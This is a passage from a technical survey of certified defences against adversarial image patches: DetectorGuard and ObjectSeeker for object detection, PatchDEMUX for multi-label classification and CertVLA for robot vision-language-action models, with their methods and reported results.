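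Demasked Smoothing also has a recovery mode, in which the copies vote on each pixel. Against a patch half the size, it certifies 46.2% of ADE20K pixels. However, it lowers the average overlap between predicted and true regions across classes from 53.1% to 24.9% on clean pictures, whereas detection leaves the segmentation unchanged. The recovery mode also allows the run-time certificate that Zhou and colleagues later pursued for classifiers in MRCert. Yatsura and colleagues estimated how often this certificate would succeed by certifying against two patches at once. Even with patches of 0.1% of the picture, it covered only 42.0% of ADE20K pixels.

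### Objects that a patch hides

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels the box. It seldom draws exactly the same boxes on two slightly different copies of a picture, so exact agreement would be a poor test. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) runs an ordinary object detector beside a cruder system that a patch can influence only locally, instead of comparing masked copies. It raises an alert when the cruder system finds evidence of an object where the detector has drawn no box.

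The defence is for hiding attacks, in which a patch makes the object detector miss something such as a pedestrian. The patch does not have to touch its victim. DetectorGuard works as follows:

1. An ordinary object detector, such as YOLOv4 or Faster R-CNN, draws its boxes.
2. BagNet-33, the network with small receptive fields that PatchGuard++ also uses, computes a feature map. A window of 8 by 8 entries slides over the map, and at each stop the system adds up the entries' scores for each class, counting negative scores as 0.
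3. Each entry collects the totals from all the windows that contain it. The system marks the entry as "object" if its best total for any class other than "background" exceeds a threshold.
4. Each box erases the marks inside it. If the remaining marks form a dense cluster, the system raises an alert. Otherwise it outputs the boxes from step 1.

A box with no marks inside it raises no alert, so BagNet can miss many objects without affecting clean performance, but it cannot protect the objects it misses. PatchGuard++ makes the same tradeoff by ignoring low-confidence predictions.

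The certificate covers one object at a time and requires the object's true box. DetectorGuard must first find the object on the clean image. Then, for every patch position, the tester sets to zero all the local scores the patch could influence. Scores cannot go below zero, so this is the worst that an attacker trying to hide the object can do. If a cluster of marks remains inside the true box for every position, the object is certified. For any patch within the bound, DetectorGuard will then either output a box over at least part of the object or raise an alert.

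That box may have the wrong label. Xiang and Mittal argue that a car can still brake for a mislabeled obstacle, and that a certified classifier could check the label where it matters, as with road signs. The theorem also does not cover patches that create boxes where there is no object.

The next table gives the 2021 results with YOLOv4 and a 32 by 32 pixel patch, which is about 0.6% of the resized picture. Average precision summarises how accurate the boxes are across detection thresholds. The last three columns give the share of true objects certified when the patch is far from the object, close to it, or on top of it.

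| Dataset | Average precision, YOLOv4 alone | With DetectorGuard | Clean pictures with a false alert | Far | Close | On top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (20 classes) | 92.9% | 92.4% | 4.0% | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
| MS COCO (80 classes) | 73.6% | 73.4% | 1.6% | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 93.1% | 92.4% | 1.7% | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% |

Xiang and Mittal call this robustness "free", and it reduces performance on clean pictures only slightly. But it gives little protection in the case that matters most, when the patch is on the car or cyclist itself. Only about one object in fifty on KITTI has a guarantee in that case. This is partly because many objects are small, with more than 44% of those in MS COCO smaller than the patch. Large objects do much better, and about 60% of the dogs in PASCAL VOC are certified against a patch close by.

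Even an object detector that made no mistakes on clean pictures would raise the PASCAL VOC figure for a distant patch only from 24.6% to 28.6%, so most of the shortfall comes from BagNet. Lowering the threshold in step 3 certifies more objects but raises more false alerts. DetectorGuard is fast because it extracts features only once. On one GPU, it takes about twice as long as the object detector alone.

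ObjectSeeker, a later defence from the same group, returns to masking the image. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that its certified robustness is 10 to 40 percentage points higher than that of earlier work, with about a 1% drop in clean performance.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker against actual patches designed to hide people. With one patch per scene, YOLOv3's average precision for people was 32.2% without a defence, 68.5% with DetectorGuard and 69.2% with ObjectSeeker. The two certified defences therefore protect far more objects in practice than their proofs cover. The best defences without a proof reached about 87%, but their advantage is harder to interpret because Zheng and colleagues also found that attacks tailored to a defence defeat many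 of the unproven ones. Average precision also has no obvious way to score an alert, so a picture with an alert and no boxes counts as a complete miss unless the tester decides otherwise.

### Several labels in one picture

A multi-label classifier lists every class it finds in a picture, such as dog, bicycle and person. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats this as a series of yes-or-no questions, one per class, and protects each answer with an existing certified defence for single labels. It uses PatchCleanser, which recovers the answer by masking twice, so PatchDEMUX raises no alerts. One run of the network gives the answers for every class, so the number of runs hardly depends on the number of classes.

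On a test picture, each class has a true answer and either has a certificate or does not. In the worst case, the attacker flips every answer without a certificate. This gives

certified precision = T / (T + A) and certified recall = T / (T + B)

where T is the number of classes that are present and certified, A the number that are absent and uncertified, and B the number that are present and uncertified. The first measure is a lower limit on the share of listed classes that are really there, and the second on the share of present classes that the system lists.

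Absent classes that lack a certificate can greatly lower certified precision. Suppose a picture from an 80-class dataset contains three classes, all certified, and four of the 77 absent classes have no certificate. Certified recall is then 100%, but certified precision is 3/7, or 43%.

Jacob and colleagues can tighten these limits when there is only one patch. Suppose dog, bicycle and person all lack certificates, so certified recall is 0. If dog and bicycle are vulnerable only to a patch in the bottom left, and person only to one near the top, no single patch can remove all three, so recall is at least one third. The tester counts the uncertified classes that are vulnerable at each patch position and takes the highest count as the most that one patch can remove. CrossCert also uses the fact that a single patch can be in only one place when it compares its two lists of vulnerable positions.

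The undefended vision transformer has an average precision of 91.1% on about 41,000 MS COCO pictures. With PatchDEMUX, using 36 masks against a 2% patch, average precision is 85.3% on clean pictures and the certified value is 41.8%, or 44.9% with the position count. On PASCAL VOC, which has fewer classes, the clean value is 92.6% and the certified value is 56.0%. Jacob and colleagues attribute much of the gap to small objects, which a mask easily hides.

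The same reduction should work for a detector that applies the strict rule and raises alerts separately for each class, and it needs only one mask per copy. It would also help with pictures such as the flagpole and the church, where two objects compete for one label, but an object that a mask hides completely would still not be certified.

### Robot actions that only have to be close

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes certified robustness for these models as largely unexplored. The models output continuous numbers, so their predictions on two masked copies of an input almost never agree exactly, and the defence has to accept actions that are close enough.

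CertVLA adapts PatchCleanser's double masking. Let A_i be the action the model proposes with mask i on the picture, and A_ij the action with masks i and j. The distance d(A_ij, A_i) is the average difference between the two, with each coordinate scaled by its possible range. Some pairs of masks disturb the model more than others even without an attack, so the defence divides each distance by Q_ij, the 95th percentile of that distance in clean runs. The robot executes A_i if, for every second mask j,

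d(A_ij, A_i) / Q_ij ≤ τ

where τ is here a tolerance, set from a separate group of clean runs. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to Q_ij to avoid division by zero.)

Some mask j covers the patch, so A_ij is the same with and without the attack. Passing the test therefore proves that the executed action lies within τ × Q_ij of one the model would have chosen with the patch region hidden. As when the strict-rule detector raises no alert, the prediction with the region hidden may be wrong. To conclude that the robot completes its task, Lu and colleagues have to assume that every run succeeds if all its actions stay this close to patch-free predictions, an assumption that no finite number of trials can prove.

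If no mask passes, the robot executes the best remaining candidate and marks the run as uncertified, which an operator could treat as an alert. The main experiments set τ so that up to half of clean runs may fail the check. With a larger tolerance, more runs would pass, but the guarantee for each would be weaker.

In simulated tasks with patch attacks, the model π0.5 succeeded in 90.8% of runs with the defence and was certified throughout in 76.5%. The certified rate describes runs under particular attacks, and a different patch could make the check fail more often, so it is not comparable to certified accuracy.

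On a real robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch, four with one, and six with the patch and the defence. Three of those six successes were certified at every step. Two extra successes in ten trials are weak evidence of a benefit. The check can also require more than 4,000 runs of the model for one decision with a grid of 64 masks, although CertVLA drops a candidate as soon as the prediction under any second mask differs too much.
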